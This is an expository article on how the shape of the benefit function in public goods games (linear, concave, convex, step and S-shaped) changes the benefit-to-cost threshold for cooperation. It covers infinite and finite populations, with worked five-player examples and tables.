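# How the shape of the benefit function changes the threshold for cooperation in public goods games

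## Benefit functions, unconditional costs and what "favoured" means

A public goods game models a group in which each member can pay a cost to help produce something that benefits all members. Economists use it to study taxes and irrigation, and biologists use it to study microbes that secrete enzymes or animals that hunt together. Members who pay are called cooperators, and those who don't are called defectors. Defectors still receive the benefit, so everyone has some reason to let others pay.

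The strength of that reason depends on what one more contribution achieves. In the best-known version of the game, every extra cooperator adds the same amount to the common benefit. Some other goods are produced only if enough members, or all of them, contribute. The relation between the number of cooperators and the benefit can take many shapes, and the question is how the shape changes the ratio of benefit to cost that cooperation needs to spread or persist.

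### The game and the gain from switching

Groups of n members form within a population of N individuals. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, define a public good as one that nobody can keep others from using and that one individual's use does not reduce for the rest. They concede that most biological examples fit this definition only roughly. An alarm call against a predator has both properties, but the enzymes that bacteria release get used up.

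The benefit function B(j) is what each group member, cooperator or defector, receives when j of the n members cooperate. It satisfies B(0) = 0, and its value when everyone cooperates, b = B(n), is the full-group benefit. Each cooperator also pays a cost c, so in a group with j cooperators a defector earns B(j) and a cooperator earns B(j) − c.

Within any one group, then, a defector is always ahead of a cooperator by c, whatever the shape of B. It is easy to conclude that defection always pays, but this compares two different players. A player who changes strategy also changes j. Suppose k of the other members cooperate. The player gets B(k) by defecting and B(k+1) − c by cooperating, and the difference is the gain from switching:

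B(k+1) − B(k) − c

This expression depends on B only through the difference B(k+1) − B(k), so a player gains nothing by contributing to a good that will be provided anyway, however valuable it is. Since k can be anything from 0 to n − 1, a game has n gains from switching. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) bases its analysis on their signs.

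*Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of a CORE Econ textbook, describes farmers who can contribute to an irrigation project. When three others contribute, a farmer named Kim gets 22 if she contributes and 24 if she does not. Her gain from switching to contributing is therefore −2, although she would be much worse off with no irrigation at all.

Many papers describe the same game with a pot and a multiplier. Each cooperator puts c into the pot, the pot grows by a factor r, and all n members share it equally. This gives B(j) = rcj/n and b = rc, so the multiplier is b/c. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the multiplier depend on the number of cooperators. This version covers every benefit function with B(0) = 0, because setting r(j) = nB(j)/(cj) reproduces B(j). The ratio b/c is then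 r(n), the multiplier when all n members cooperate.

### Shapes of the benefit function

The linear benefit function is B(j) = bj/n, where each cooperator adds b/n. Kim's irrigation project is linear, and so is the usual laboratory game, in which strangers pay money into a pool that the experimenter multiplies and divides. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* explains that experimenters pick a multiplier at which the group earns most if everyone pays and each individual earns most by paying nothing. The gain from switching in a linear game is b/n − c for every k, so a player doesn't need to know what the others will do. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) describes the two-player case of this constant gain under its usual name, "equal gains from switching".

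Benefits are concave if each further cooperator adds less than the one before. Yeast cells secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, which feed neighbouring cells as well as the cell that secreted it. Archetti and Scheuring list invertase among the molecules whose effect generally levels off as the concentration rises. Benefits are convex if each further cooperator adds more than the one before, as happens with economies of scale. If neighbours pool money for a bulk order and the unit price falls with the size of the order, each new contribution buys more than the last. In 2006, Hauert, Michor, Nowak and Doebeli proposed a formula that covers both cases with one parameter, w. Each cooperator after the first adds w times what the previous one added, so the benefit function is concave if w < 1, linear if w = 1 and convex if w > 1.

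An S-shaped function is convex at first and concave later. Some enzymes consist of several units with active sites that help one another bind, and their effect follows such a curve: almost nothing at low concentration, then a steep rise, then saturation. Archetti and Scheuring write the shape as

B(j) = b · [a(j) − a(0)] / [a(n) − a(0)], where a(j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(h − j)))

Here h is the position of the steepest point and s is the steepness. B(n) equals b for every h and s, so the shape can vary while the full-group benefit stays fixed. The curve approaches the linear function as s approaches zero, and a sudden jump as s grows. It is mostly convex when h is near n and mostly concave when h is near 0. All the shapes so far are graded benefits, meaning that B rises in several steps as the number of cooperators increases.

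A step function B(j) is zero when j is below some number m, called the provision point, and equals b from m upwards. If it takes three people to drag a fallen tree off a road, two achieve nothing and a fourth adds nothing. Models of collective risk have the same structure. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), a group succeeds only with a minimum number of cooperators, which the players do not know but can pay to find out. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (2024) includes a hybrid version of the game, in which the reward is zero below the provision point and then grows in proportion to the share of cooperators.

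With m = 1 the step game is the volunteer's dilemma. One telephone call is enough to report a power cut, and one alarm call may be enough to warn a whole group of animals. Each member would pay c sooner than go without the good, as long as b exceeds c, but would like it even better if somebody else paid. (Archetti and Scheuring use the name for any provision point. Here it means m = 1 only.)

At the other end, m = n gives the all-or-nothing benefit, which a single defector prevents. For example, if five landowners behind a sea wall are each responsible for one stretch of it, a gap in any stretch floods all five. The two-player case is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

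Most of the older theory assumes linear benefits, but real cases are hard to find. Archetti and Scheuring knew of none outside laboratory experiments. *Why humans might help strangers* is more tentative about people, but suggests that contributions to group defence in war have non-linear returns, because a group's chance of survival is unlikely to rise in equal steps with the number of defenders.

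### Five players, four shapes

Take groups of n = 5, the size Wang and colleagues use in their simulations, and four benefit functions that all reach the same b when everyone cooperates: the linear one and the steps with m = 1, m = 3 and m = 5. Let b = 4c. In the linear game this is a multiplier of 4, and each c that a member pays in brings that same member back 0.8c. The benefit to each member, in units of c, is:

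| Shape | B(0) | B(1) | B(2) | B(3) | B(4) | B(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| m = 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| m = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| m = 5 (all-or-nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Subtracting c from each step gives the gains from switching, again in units of c, for a player with k cooperators among the other four members:

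| Shape | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| m = 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| m = 3 | −1 | −1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| m = 5 (all-or-nothing) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 |

In the linear game, cooperation costs a player a little in every situation. In the step games, it costs the full c in four of the five situations and earns 3c in the other, where the player's contribution decides whether the good is produced.

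Every row of gains adds up to −1. The steps of a benefit function add up to b whatever its shape, and subtracting five costs of c leaves b − 5c. Changing the shape while keeping b fixed only moves the gains between values of k. Whether this matters depends on how often players find themselves at each k and how much each k counts for the criterion in use.

Under all four shapes, each member ends up with 3c if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects. But full cooperation is not always best for the group. In the volunteer's dilemma, one cooperator produces 4c for each of five members at a total cost of c, a surplus of 19c. Five cooperators produce the same benefit at a total cost of 5c, which reduces the surplus to 15c. In the linear and all-or-nothing games, the surplus is largest when all five cooperate.

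### Unconditional and conditional costs

The tables assume that a cooperator bears the cost c whether or not the good appears. Allen, Khwaja and colleagues (2024) call this an unconditional cost in *Nonlinear social evolution and the emergence of collective action*. For example, a yeast cell that makes invertase uses energy even if its neighbours make none and the sugar drifts away. Likewise, in the stag hunts of *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, cooperators bear the cost and receive nothing if their group has too few of them to produce the good.

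A cooperator with a conditional cost pays only if enough others cooperate to produce the benefit. Allen and colleagues give the example of quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a signal molecule and respond to its concentration, so they can hold back a costly joint action until there is enough support for it. A crowdfunding campaign that refunds all pledges when it misses its target also makes the cost conditional.

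For a step function, the change removes the losses below the provision point. With m = 3 and b = 4c, the gains from switching become 0, 0, +3c, −c and −c. With m = 5 they become 0, 0, 0, 0 and +3c, so a player can never lose by switching to cooperation. With unconditional costs, the four zeros in this all-or-nothing game would be losses. We can therefore infer little about one kind of cost from a result about the other, and some apparent disagreements about step-shaped goods arise from different assumptions about costs.

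In other models, cooperators share the cost. In the snowdrift game, both players get b if at least one cooperates. A lone cooperator bears the full cost c, but two cooperators bear c/2 each, so the cost to each falls as the number of cooperators rises. From here on, c is unconditional and the same for every cooperator unless stated otherwise.

### Five meanings of "favoured"

"Selection favours cooperation" can mean at least five things. Three of them concern very large populations in which groups form at random and the strategy with the higher average payoff spreads through reproduction or imitation.

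A lone cooperator in a population of defectors has no cooperating partners, so it benefits from cooperating if the gain from switching at k = 0 is positive. A lone defector among cooperators has n − 1 cooperating partners, so full cooperation resists defectors if the gain from switching at k = n − 1 is positive. Peña and colleagues prove that the gains at these two ends of the list are sufficient to decide the two cases. If the gain at one end is exactly zero, as happens with conditional costs, the nearest non-zero gain takes its place.

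Another question is whether a stable mixture exists, meaning a proportion of cooperators at which both strategies earn the same on average and to which the population returns after a small disturbance. The answer depends on all the gains from switching, each weighted by how often its value of k occurs.

In the running example, whether cooperation is favoured depends on both the benefit function and the test. In the volunteer's dilemma, a rare cooperator gains 3c, but full cooperation does not last because a defector among four cooperators saves c and loses nothing. In the all-or-nothing game, a rare cooperator loses but full cooperation lasts. With m = 3, a rare cooperator loses and full cooperation also fails, though the +3c in the middle of the list makes a stable mixture possible. The linear game at b = 4c fails all three tests.

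In a finite population, chance also matters. Without new mutations, one strategy eventually takes over by luck or by advantage. The fixation probability of a mutant is the chance that its descendants or imitators eventually make up the whole population. If the mutation does not affect payoffs, each of the N individuals is equally likely to found the future population, so the fixation probability is 1/N.

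Absolute success means that a single cooperator among defectors takes over with a probability above 1/N. Relative success means that a cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a defector is to take over a population of cooperators. Allen and colleagues define "selection favors" in the relative sense, and show that it is equivalent to cooperators being more common in the long run when mutations are very rare. Wang and colleagues say that selection favours a strategy if its long-run share, again with very rare mutations, exceeds the share expected by chance. With two strategies that share is one half, so their criterion is also relative success.

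Cooperation can have absolute success without relative success, or the reverse. As an invented example, let N = 100, so that 1/N is 0.01, and suppose a cooperator takes over with probability 0.012 and a defector with probability 0.015. Cooperation then has absolute but not relative success, and over the long run cooperators make up the whole population about 44 per cent of the time (0.012/0.027). This can happen when either type has an advantage while rare, as in the volunteer's dilemma. When either type has a disadvantage while rare, as in the all-or-nothing game, the probabilities might be 0.008 for a cooperator and 0.006 for a defector, which would give cooperation relative but not absolute success.

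Most exact results on fixation assume weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly change who reproduces or whom others imitate. This assumption does not restrict the shape of the benefit function.

A cooperation threshold is the smallest ratio b/c at which cooperation meets a stated criterion. A benefit function can have a different threshold for each criterion, and for some criteria it may have none because no benefit is large enough. For example, the volunteer's dilemma has no threshold for full cooperation, because the fifth cooperator adds nothing to the good at any b but always incurs the cost c.

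## Which levels of cooperation are stable in very large mixed populations

The gains from switching at the two ends of the list determine what happens when cooperators are very rare or nearly universal. In any other population, some players have no cooperators in their group and others have several, so selection depends on the average gain across these groups.

### From gains from switching to growth rates

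Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population in which groups of n form at random, play once and dissolve. Each of a player's n − 1 co-players is a cooperator with probability x, so exactly k of them cooperate with probability C(n−1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(n−1−k), where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n − 1. Cooperators and defectors face the same odds. The difference between their average payoffs is therefore the average gain from switching:

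g(x) = Σ C(n−1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(n−1−k) [B(k+1) − B(k) − c], summed over k = 0, …, n − 1

With five players and half the population cooperating, the weights on k = 0 to 4 are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. For the step function with m = 3 and b = 4c, cooperating gains a player 3c at k = 2 and loses them c at any other k, so g(1/2) = (6/16)·3c − (10/16)·c = 0.5c. Cooperators earn more on average than defectors because a cooperator's own contribution determines whether the group has the good in 6 cases out of 16, which is often enough to outweigh the cost of contributing.

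Replicator dynamics is the standard model of what happens next. The share of a strategy grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the average payoff of the whole population. Cooperators exceed the population average by (1 − x)g(x), which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x)

Since x and 1 − x are positive in any mixture, the sign of g(x) alone determines whether cooperators increase. The population does not change at x = 0, at x = 1 or at any mixture where g(x) = 0. If g goes from positive to negative as x rises through such a mixture, the mixture is stable, because cooperation is unprofitable when there are more cooperators than this and profitable when there are fewer. If g goes from negative to positive, the mixture is a tipping point, below which cooperators die out and above which they increase.

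The equation can describe either reproduction or imitation. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) simulated 12,000 players who copied one another with a probability that depended on the difference in payoffs. The final shares of cooperators agreed closely with the equation. Peña and colleagues point out that the equation can also describe a population in which everybody cooperates with the same probability x, and x evolves. The stable values of x are the same as the stable shares of cooperators.

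### Counting sign changes

The average gain g(x) is a polynomial of degree up to n − 1. No general formula gives the zeros of a polynomial of degree five or more, so one usually can't solve g(x) = 0 by algebra for groups of six or more. Most earlier authors picked a particular benefit function and worked through it by hand or by computer. Peña and colleagues found that much of this work was unnecessary, because the signs of the gains already determine most of the answer.

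Write the n gains in order, from k = 0 to k = n − 1, strike out any zeros, and count how often the sign changes. As before, full defection is stable if the first remaining gain is negative, and full cooperation if the last one is positive. For the mixtures in between, their theorem gives a limit:

The number of mixtures with g(x) = 0 equals the number of sign changes, or falls short of it by an even number. (A mixture where g touches zero without crossing counts at least twice.)

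This holds for a benefit function of any shape. Dividing g(x) by (1 − x)^(n−1) and writing t for x/(1 − x), the number of cooperators per defector, gives a polynomial in t. Its coefficient on t^k is the gain at k multiplied by C(n−1, k), which is positive, so the coefficients have the same signs as the gains. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive zeros of this polynomial is at most the number of sign changes among its coefficients.

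The rule has a short proof when there is only one sign change. Suppose the gains are negative for small k and positive from some k = s onwards. If we divide the polynomial by t^s, every negative term shrinks towards zero as t grows and no positive term shrinks, so the total rises throughout and crosses zero once.

If there are several sign changes, we can multiply the polynomial by a power of t that makes the exponents negative before one of the sign changes and positive after it, and then differentiate. Differentiation multiplies each coefficient by its exponent, which reverses only the signs before the chosen place, so the derivative's coefficients have one fewer sign change. Since a function must turn between any two of its zeros, it can have at most one more zero than its derivative. Repeating the step until no sign changes remain shows that the zeros cannot outnumber the sign changes.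 The number of sign changes and the number of times g crosses zero are both odd if the first and last gains have opposite signs, and both even if they have the same sign, so the two numbers differ by an even number.

Mathematicians call a sum with these binomial weights a polynomial in Bernstein form. Its curve follows the shape of its coefficients, a property used in computer-aided design. Here the coefficients are the gains, so if the gains rise with k, then g rises with x, and if the gains rise and then fall, so does g. Others had already seen parts of this connection. Gokhale and Traulsen, for example, noted in 2010 that the sign changes set an upper limit on the number of mixtures.

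There can be fewer mixtures than sign changes. Suppose a good comes in two equal halves, the first when two of five members cooperate and the second when four do, and let b = 5c. As the number of other cooperators rises from zero to four, the gains from cooperating are −c, +1.5c, −c, +1.5c and −c. These change sign four times, so there could be four mixtures, two or none. Solving the equation gives two, a tipping point at 17 per cent cooperators and a stable mixture at 83 per cent. Because groups form at random, the expected gain averages over both steps and is positive everywhere between these two points. Solving the equation is necessary only with two or more sign changes, and most of the standard shapes have at most two.

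### Linear, concave and convex benefits

In the linear game, the gain g(x) is b/n − c at every x. Cooperators take over from any starting share if b > nc and die out if b < nc. The cooperation threshold for b/c is therefore n, both for rare cooperators to increase and for full cooperation to last, and no mixture is stable. For example, with five players and b = 4c, the population ends in full defection.

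Long before the general theorem, Motro (1991) proved in *Co-operation and defection* that a concave or convex benefit with a constant cost allows at most one mixture. His example was a flock that feeds on rich but rare clumps of food, in which each bird can help search or wait for others to find something. Counting sign changes gives the same result. With a concave benefit, each further cooperator adds less than the one before, so the sign can change only from positive to negative, and the mixture is stable. It exists when the first cooperator adds more than c and the last adds less. With a convex benefit, each further cooperator adds more, and the single mixture is a tipping point.

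The formula of Hauert and colleagues, in which each further cooperator adds w times as much as the one before, makes this concrete. Let β be what the first cooperator adds to each member's benefit. A player with k cooperating co-players adds βw^k, and averaging over k gives

g(x) = β[1 + (w − 1)x]^(n−1) − c

Rare cooperators increase if β > c, and full cooperation lasts if βw^(n−1) > c. To compare shapes at the same full-group benefit, we have to express β through b, using b = β(1 + w + … + w^(n−1)). For five players the cooperation thresholds are:

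| Shape | b/c for rare cooperators to increase | b/c for full cooperation to last |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | 1 | none |
| Concave, w = 1/2 | 1.94 | 31 |
| Linear | 5 | 5 |
| Convex, w = 2 | 31 | 1.94 |
| m = 5 (all-or-nothing) | none | 1 |

The pattern is general because the average step is b/n whatever the function's shape. In a concave function, the first step is at least that large and the last at most that large, and in a convex function the reverse is true. Compared with linear benefits at the same b, concavity makes it easier for cooperation to start and harder for it to become universal. Llabrés and colleagues find that the condition for rare cooperators to increase does not depend on curvature, but this is because they hold the first cooperator's contribution fixed instead of the full-group benefit, and rare cooperators only ever experience the first contribution.

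At b = 4c, the concave function with w = 1/2 has a stable mixture with 33 per cent cooperators, and the convex function with w = 2 has a tipping point at 67 per cent cooperators. As b/c slowly increases, the share of cooperators under concave benefits rises gradually from zero at b/c = 1.94 to 100 per cent at b/c = 31. Under convex benefits, a population of defectors remains all defectors until b/c reaches 31, and then switches to full cooperation. If b/c falls again, the population continues to cooperate fully until the ratio drops below 1.94.

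The volunteer's dilemma is the extreme concave case. A player's contribution matters only if none of the n − 1 others cooperates, so g(x) = b(1 − x)^(n−1) − c. With five players and b = 4c, this is zero when (1 − x)^4 = 1/4, which gives a stable mixture with 29 per cent cooperators. About 18 per cent of groups then have no volunteer and don't get the good. A cooperator always gets b − c = 3c, and defectors in the mixture average the same. Everyone would also get 3c if all cooperated, because the mixture's fewer contributions offset the benefits lost in groups without a volunteer.

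In the all-or-nothing game, a contribution matters only if all the others cooperate, so g(x) = bx^(n−1) − c. For groups of five with b = 4c, the tipping point is the fourth root of 1/4, or 71 per cent. Above that share, a player has a better than one in four chance of meeting four cooperators, so the expected benefit of contributing exceeds its cost. Full defection and full cooperation are both stable whenever b is greater than c. No other benefit function can keep full cooperation stable at a lower ratio of b to c, since the last cooperator can never add more than b.

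To reach a stable level of cooperation, the share of cooperators must first pass a tipping point. That point is still 32 per cent when the benefit is raised to 100c, and it is 93 per cent in groups of twenty with b = 4c. Nothing in the model lets a few cooperators increase to that share, though chance in a finite population or the grouping of relatives could.

### Intermediate provision points and S-shaped benefits

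When m lies strictly between 1 and n, the gains are negative, then positive once, then negative again. Full defection is stable, full cooperation is not, and there are either two mixtures or none. Bach, Helvik and Christiansen (2006) analysed provision points of this kind in *The evolution of n-player cooperation*, starting with three players and with group foraging in mind. They found that cooperators persist only beyond a critical combination of cost and benefit, and even then a tipping point keeps them from entering a population of defectors.

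We can calculate the critical combination from the chance that a player is pivotal, meaning that exactly m − 1 of the others cooperate. Only then does the player's contribution produce the good:

g(x) = b · C(n−1, m−1) x^(m−1) (1 − x)^(n−m) − c

For n = 5 and m = 3, the chance of being pivotal is 6x²(1 − x)², which peaks at 3/8 when half the population cooperates. So g can be positive only if 3b/8 > c, which means b/c must exceed 8/3. At b = 4c, g is zero when x(1 − x) = 1/√24, or at about 29 and 71 per cent cooperators. The lower value is the tipping point and the upper one is the stable mixture. These figures match those for the volunteer's dilemma and the all-or-nothing game only because of rounding. As c rises to 3b/8, the two mixtures converge at 50 per cent, and above that cost neither exists. A slight rise in cost can therefore take a population from about half cooperators to none,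 and reversing the rise does not restore cooperation.

A stable mixture can also give its members a lower average payoff than full cooperation would. With m = 3 and b = 4c, about 86 per cent of groups obtain the good, and the average payoff is 2.7c, compared with 3c under full cooperation.

Smoothing the step changes the numbers but not the pattern. Take the S-shaped formula of Archetti and Scheuring with steepness s = 2 and the steepest point at h = 2.5. At b = 4c the tipping point moves to 31 per cent and the stable mixture to 69 per cent, and the minimum ratio for any cooperation rises from 2.67 to 3.41. An S-shaped function need not have flat ends, however, so more outcomes are possible. Archetti (2018), in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods*, lists five cases, which also follow from the theorem. They depend on where c lies relative to the first step B(1) − B(0), the last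 step B(n) − B(n−1), and the peak of the average step, g(x) + c:

| Where the cost lies | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Above the peak of the average step | Full defection |
| Below the peak, above the first and last steps | Full defection and a mixture, with a tipping point between them |
| Above the first step, below the last | Full defection and full cooperation, with a tipping point between them |
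| Above the last step, below the first | A mixture |
| Below both the first and last steps | Full cooperation |

The order can also be reversed, with the stable mixture below the tipping point. Llabrés and colleagues let players play some games in pairs and others in threes. If the pairs have diminishing returns and the threes increasing returns, the average gain from cooperating can fall and then rise as cooperators become more common. Some combinations then produce this reversed order, and full cooperation is also stable. Either kind of game alone would allow at most one equilibrium mixture, stable or unstable.

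A more effective good doesn't necessarily help cooperators when they are rare. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models groups in which defectors raise the risk of a shared disaster. Some cooperators bear an extra cost to provide protection, which lowers the risk for everybody but works only once a quorum of them has joined. Cross-border disease surveillance is an example given in the paper. Because the quorum is at least two, a lone protector near full defection bears the cost but protects nobody, so the effectiveness of the protection doesn't affect whether protectors can increase from there. Sufficiently effective protection creates a stable mixture of protectors and defectors, but the population reaches it only if it starts close enough. For some parameters, full defection, full cooperation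 and this mixture are all stable.

It is less clear that the stable mixture is robust when players choose how much to give instead of whether to give. Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, let the size of contributions evolve. With linear benefits, players end up giving nothing. With a step function, giving just enough to reach the provision point is an equilibrium, but a few invading non-contributors destroy it. With their S-shaped function and a high enough return, all players give more than half, and this equilibrium withstands invasion. Deng and Chu conclude that a step function is a poor substitute for an S-shaped one, whereas Archetti and Scheuring consider it a good approximation.

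The fragility may arise because, if everyone gives exactly what is needed, a single non-contributor brings the group below the provision point. In the yes-or-no game with m = 3, by contrast, the stable mixture has on average 3.6 cooperators in a group of five, which is above the threshold of three. The robustness that Deng and Chu find also depends on their choice of curve. They report that the curve used by Archetti and Scheuring also produces an unstable level, which makes the stable one fragile.

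*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) uses a similar curve and finds the same pattern as in the yes-or-no game. If the steep part of the curve comes early, there is a single stable contribution. If it comes in the middle, there is a stable contribution and a tipping point, and if it comes late, there is only a tipping point.

### Can a higher provision point help?

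De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, argues that a good which needs more cooperators can be easier to sustain. If a group of n players needs m cooperators to produce the good, a player is most likely to be pivotal when the share of cooperators in the population is (m − 1)/(n − 1). This peak probability is lowest for middle values of m, because groups vary a lot when half the population cooperates, and any particular number of cooperators is rare. Groups vary little when nearly everyone cooperates, so it is common for all but one of the others to cooperate.

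For five players, the highest possible chance of being pivotal is 1 for m = 1, 27/64 for m = 2, 3/8 for m = 3, 27/64 for m = 4 and 1 for m = 5. The minimum b/c for any stable cooperation is one divided by this number:

| Provision point | Minimum b/c | Tipping point at b = 4c | Stable share of cooperators at b = 4c |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 1 | none | 29% |
| m = 2 | 2.37 | 8% | 50% |
| m = 3 | 2.67 | 29% | 71% |
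| m = 4 | 2.37 | 50% | 92% |
| m = 5 | 1 | 71% | 100% |

At b = 2.5c, cooperation cannot persist with m = 3, but with m = 4 a mixture of 82 per cent cooperators is stable. The value of m matters more in large groups. The minimum b/c needed for cooperation to persist never exceeds e, about 2.72, for m = 2 and m = n − 1, but for m in the middle it grows roughly with the square root of the group size. In a group of 101 with m = 51 it is about 12.6, still far below the 101 that linear benefits would require.

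De Jaegher connects the result to Kropotkin's idea that harsh conditions promote cooperation. Larger prey, for example, may take more hunters to bring down. But the comparison holds the benefit b fixed, and larger prey also feeds more animals, so in practice the provision point and the benefit may well change together.

The third column shows that the tipping point rises with m. This is the main weakness of high provision points, because it makes cooperation harder to reach even where they make it possible to keep. De Jaegher measures the chance that cooperation evolves by the range of starting shares that lead to it, which treats every starting share as equally likely. At b = 4c, this range shrinks steadily from the whole scale for m = 1 to 29 per cent of it for m = 5. At b = 2.5c, it is 100, 82, 0, 32 and 20 per cent for m = 1 to 5, so it partly recovers above m = 3 but stays well below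 its size at m = 1 or 2. If cooperation is a new trait, the share of cooperators starts near zero, where cooperation fails to spread for every m above 1.

De Jaegher limits the claim to fairly high costs. When costs are low enough for cooperation to persist at every m, he finds that the effect depends on how one measures cooperation. In the table, for instance, the stable share rises with m while the range of favourable starting points shrinks. The safest conclusion is that a high provision point helps to preserve existing cooperation when b/c is too low for an intermediate one to do so.

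### Costs that depend on the outcome

If cooperators lose their contribution only when their group succeeds, the losses below the provision point disappear, and the first nonzero gain from cooperating is the positive one at k = m − 1. Full defection is then unstable for any b above c. If m is below n, there is exactly one mixed equilibrium, which is stable. If m = n, full cooperation is the only stable outcome.

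In the running example with m = 3, the average gain in units of c becomes 18x²(1 − x)² − 4x³(1 − x) − x⁴, which is zero at 73 per cent cooperators. For m = 1 to 5, the stable shares at b = 4c are 29, 51, 73, 92 and 100 per cent. These are almost the same as with unconditional costs, but there are no longer any tipping points, so the population can reach them from any starting point with some cooperators. The minimum b/c is now 1 for every provision point, so intermediate ones are no longer at a disadvantage.

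However, rare cooperators have only a tiny advantage. With m = 3 and one per cent cooperators, it is less than 0.002c, because hardly any groups contain the other two cooperators that a player needs. An unconditional cost of even a small fraction of c, such as the cost of maintaining a signalling system, would bring back a tipping point.

Economists have also studied this case. Höffler (1999), in *Some play fair, some don't*, studied workers and employers and found that fair and unfair workers coexist. Herold (2003), in *Carrot or Stick?*, considered groups in which some people move first and can help the others at a cost to themselves. The second movers are either selfish or "rewarders", who bear a cost to reward help. First movers do not know whom they will meet, but they know how many rewarders their group contains, and they help only if there are enough. Rewarders therefore provide a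 public good for all second movers in the group once their number reaches this minimum, called the provision point, and they bear the cost only when they receive help. Herold proves that rewarders can invade a selfish population and end up in a stable mixture with it, unless the provision point requires every second mover to be a rewarder, in which case rewarders take over. The result holds for any process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster, not only for replicator dynamics.

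He also shows that a higher provision point increases the share of rewarders, because fewer selfish players can free-ride without losing the help. This result supports a version of De Jaegher's claim without the dip in the middle, but only when costs are conditional on success.

In Herold's other case, "punishers" bear a cost to punish first movers who refuse to help, so the cost arises only when a group has too few punishers to secure help. A player who becomes a punisher loses if the group still falls short of the provision point, gains if the switch brings the group exactly to it, and is unaffected if enough others already punish. This leaves one tipping point between two stable extremes, in which either nobody or everybody is a punisher. With five players, m = 3 and b = 4c, the tipping point is 23 per cent, and above it cooperation becomes universal. Conditional costs can therefore remove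 the barrier to rare cooperators if they arise when the group succeeds, or preserve it if they arise when the group fails.

When a population can include both rewarders and punishers, rewarders can help punishers spread. *Carrot or Stick?* (Herold, 2012) finds that rewarders can spread among selfish players first. Their presence makes first movers more willing to help, so fewer punishers are needed to tip a group into cooperation, and those punishers have to punish less often. Herold's online appendix (2012) proves that if punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff by a small enough amount, punishers then displace everyone else, including the rewarders.

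## When the shape drops out in finite mixed populations

In a very large population, cooperators who start below a tipping point die out, and a stable mixture lasts forever. In a finite population, chance in reproduction and imitation can carry a few cooperators past the tipping point or remove the last ones from a stable mixture. The two types can therefore be compared by how often each takes over. The ratio of these two probabilities depends only on b, c, n and N, not on the shape of the benefit function. The shape does affect each probability on its own, but only through the average of B(1) to B(n).

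### Takeover one player at a time

Let i be the number of cooperators in a population of N. Groups of n form at random, and every player earns the average payoff for its strategy. Then one player, picked at random, looks at another and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ × difference)),

where the difference is the other player's payoff minus the first player's own. The number δ is the strength of selection. If δ is zero, copying is a coin toss. If δ is large, players almost always copy those who earn more and almost never those who earn less. Wang and colleagues use this rule, which biologists call pairwise comparison with a Fermi function.

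Players cannot be their own co-players, so in a population of N with i cooperators, a cooperator draws its n − 1 co-players from i − 1 cooperators and N − i defectors, while a defector draws them from i cooperators and N − i − 1 defectors. The difference d(i) is the average payoff of a cooperator minus that of a defector. In a very large population, d(i) is the average gain g(x) from the previous section, with x = i/N. In a small population, d(i) is lower than g(x) because a defector's co-players are slightly more likely to be cooperators.

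The number of cooperators changes by at most one at a time. A cooperator is as likely to look at a defector as the reverse, so only the copying probabilities can tilt the outcome, and the odds that the next change is upwards are e^(δd(i)) to 1. The fixation probability of a single cooperator follows from these odds:

ρ_C = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−δ[d(1) + … + d(j)])), summed over j = 1, …, N − 1

If δ = 0, each of the N − 1 terms in the sum equals 1 and ρ_C is 1/N. If cooperators earn less than defectors when cooperators are few, the terms are large and ρ_C is small. The fixation probability of a single defector, ρ_D, has the same form with the path reversed.

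If mutations are so rare that each mutant's descendants die out or take over before the next mutant appears, the population spends nearly all its time with only cooperators or only defectors. It leaves the all-defector state at a rate proportional to ρ_C and the all-cooperator state at a rate proportional to ρ_D, so in the long run it consists of cooperators for a fraction ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) of the time.

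This fraction depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is much simpler than either of them. A takeover by cooperators passes through every value of i from 1 to N − 1, and a takeover by defectors passes through the same values in the opposite direction. The ratio is the product of the odds at all of them:

ρ_C/ρ_D = e^(δ[d(1) + d(2) + … + d(N−1)])

Cooperation therefore has relative success if the payoff differences have a positive sum over all possible numbers of cooperators, with each number weighted equally.

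### Why the steps cancel

In a large population, this total is N times the area under the curve g(x) between x = 0 and x = 1. The curve is an average of the n gains from switching, weighted by C(n−1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(n−1−k). The area under each weight is 1/n.

To see why, pick n random numbers between 0 and 1 and call the first one x. The weight is the probability that exactly k of the other n − 1 numbers are smaller than x. Since x is equally likely to have any rank among the n numbers, each value of k from 0 to n − 1 has probability 1/n.

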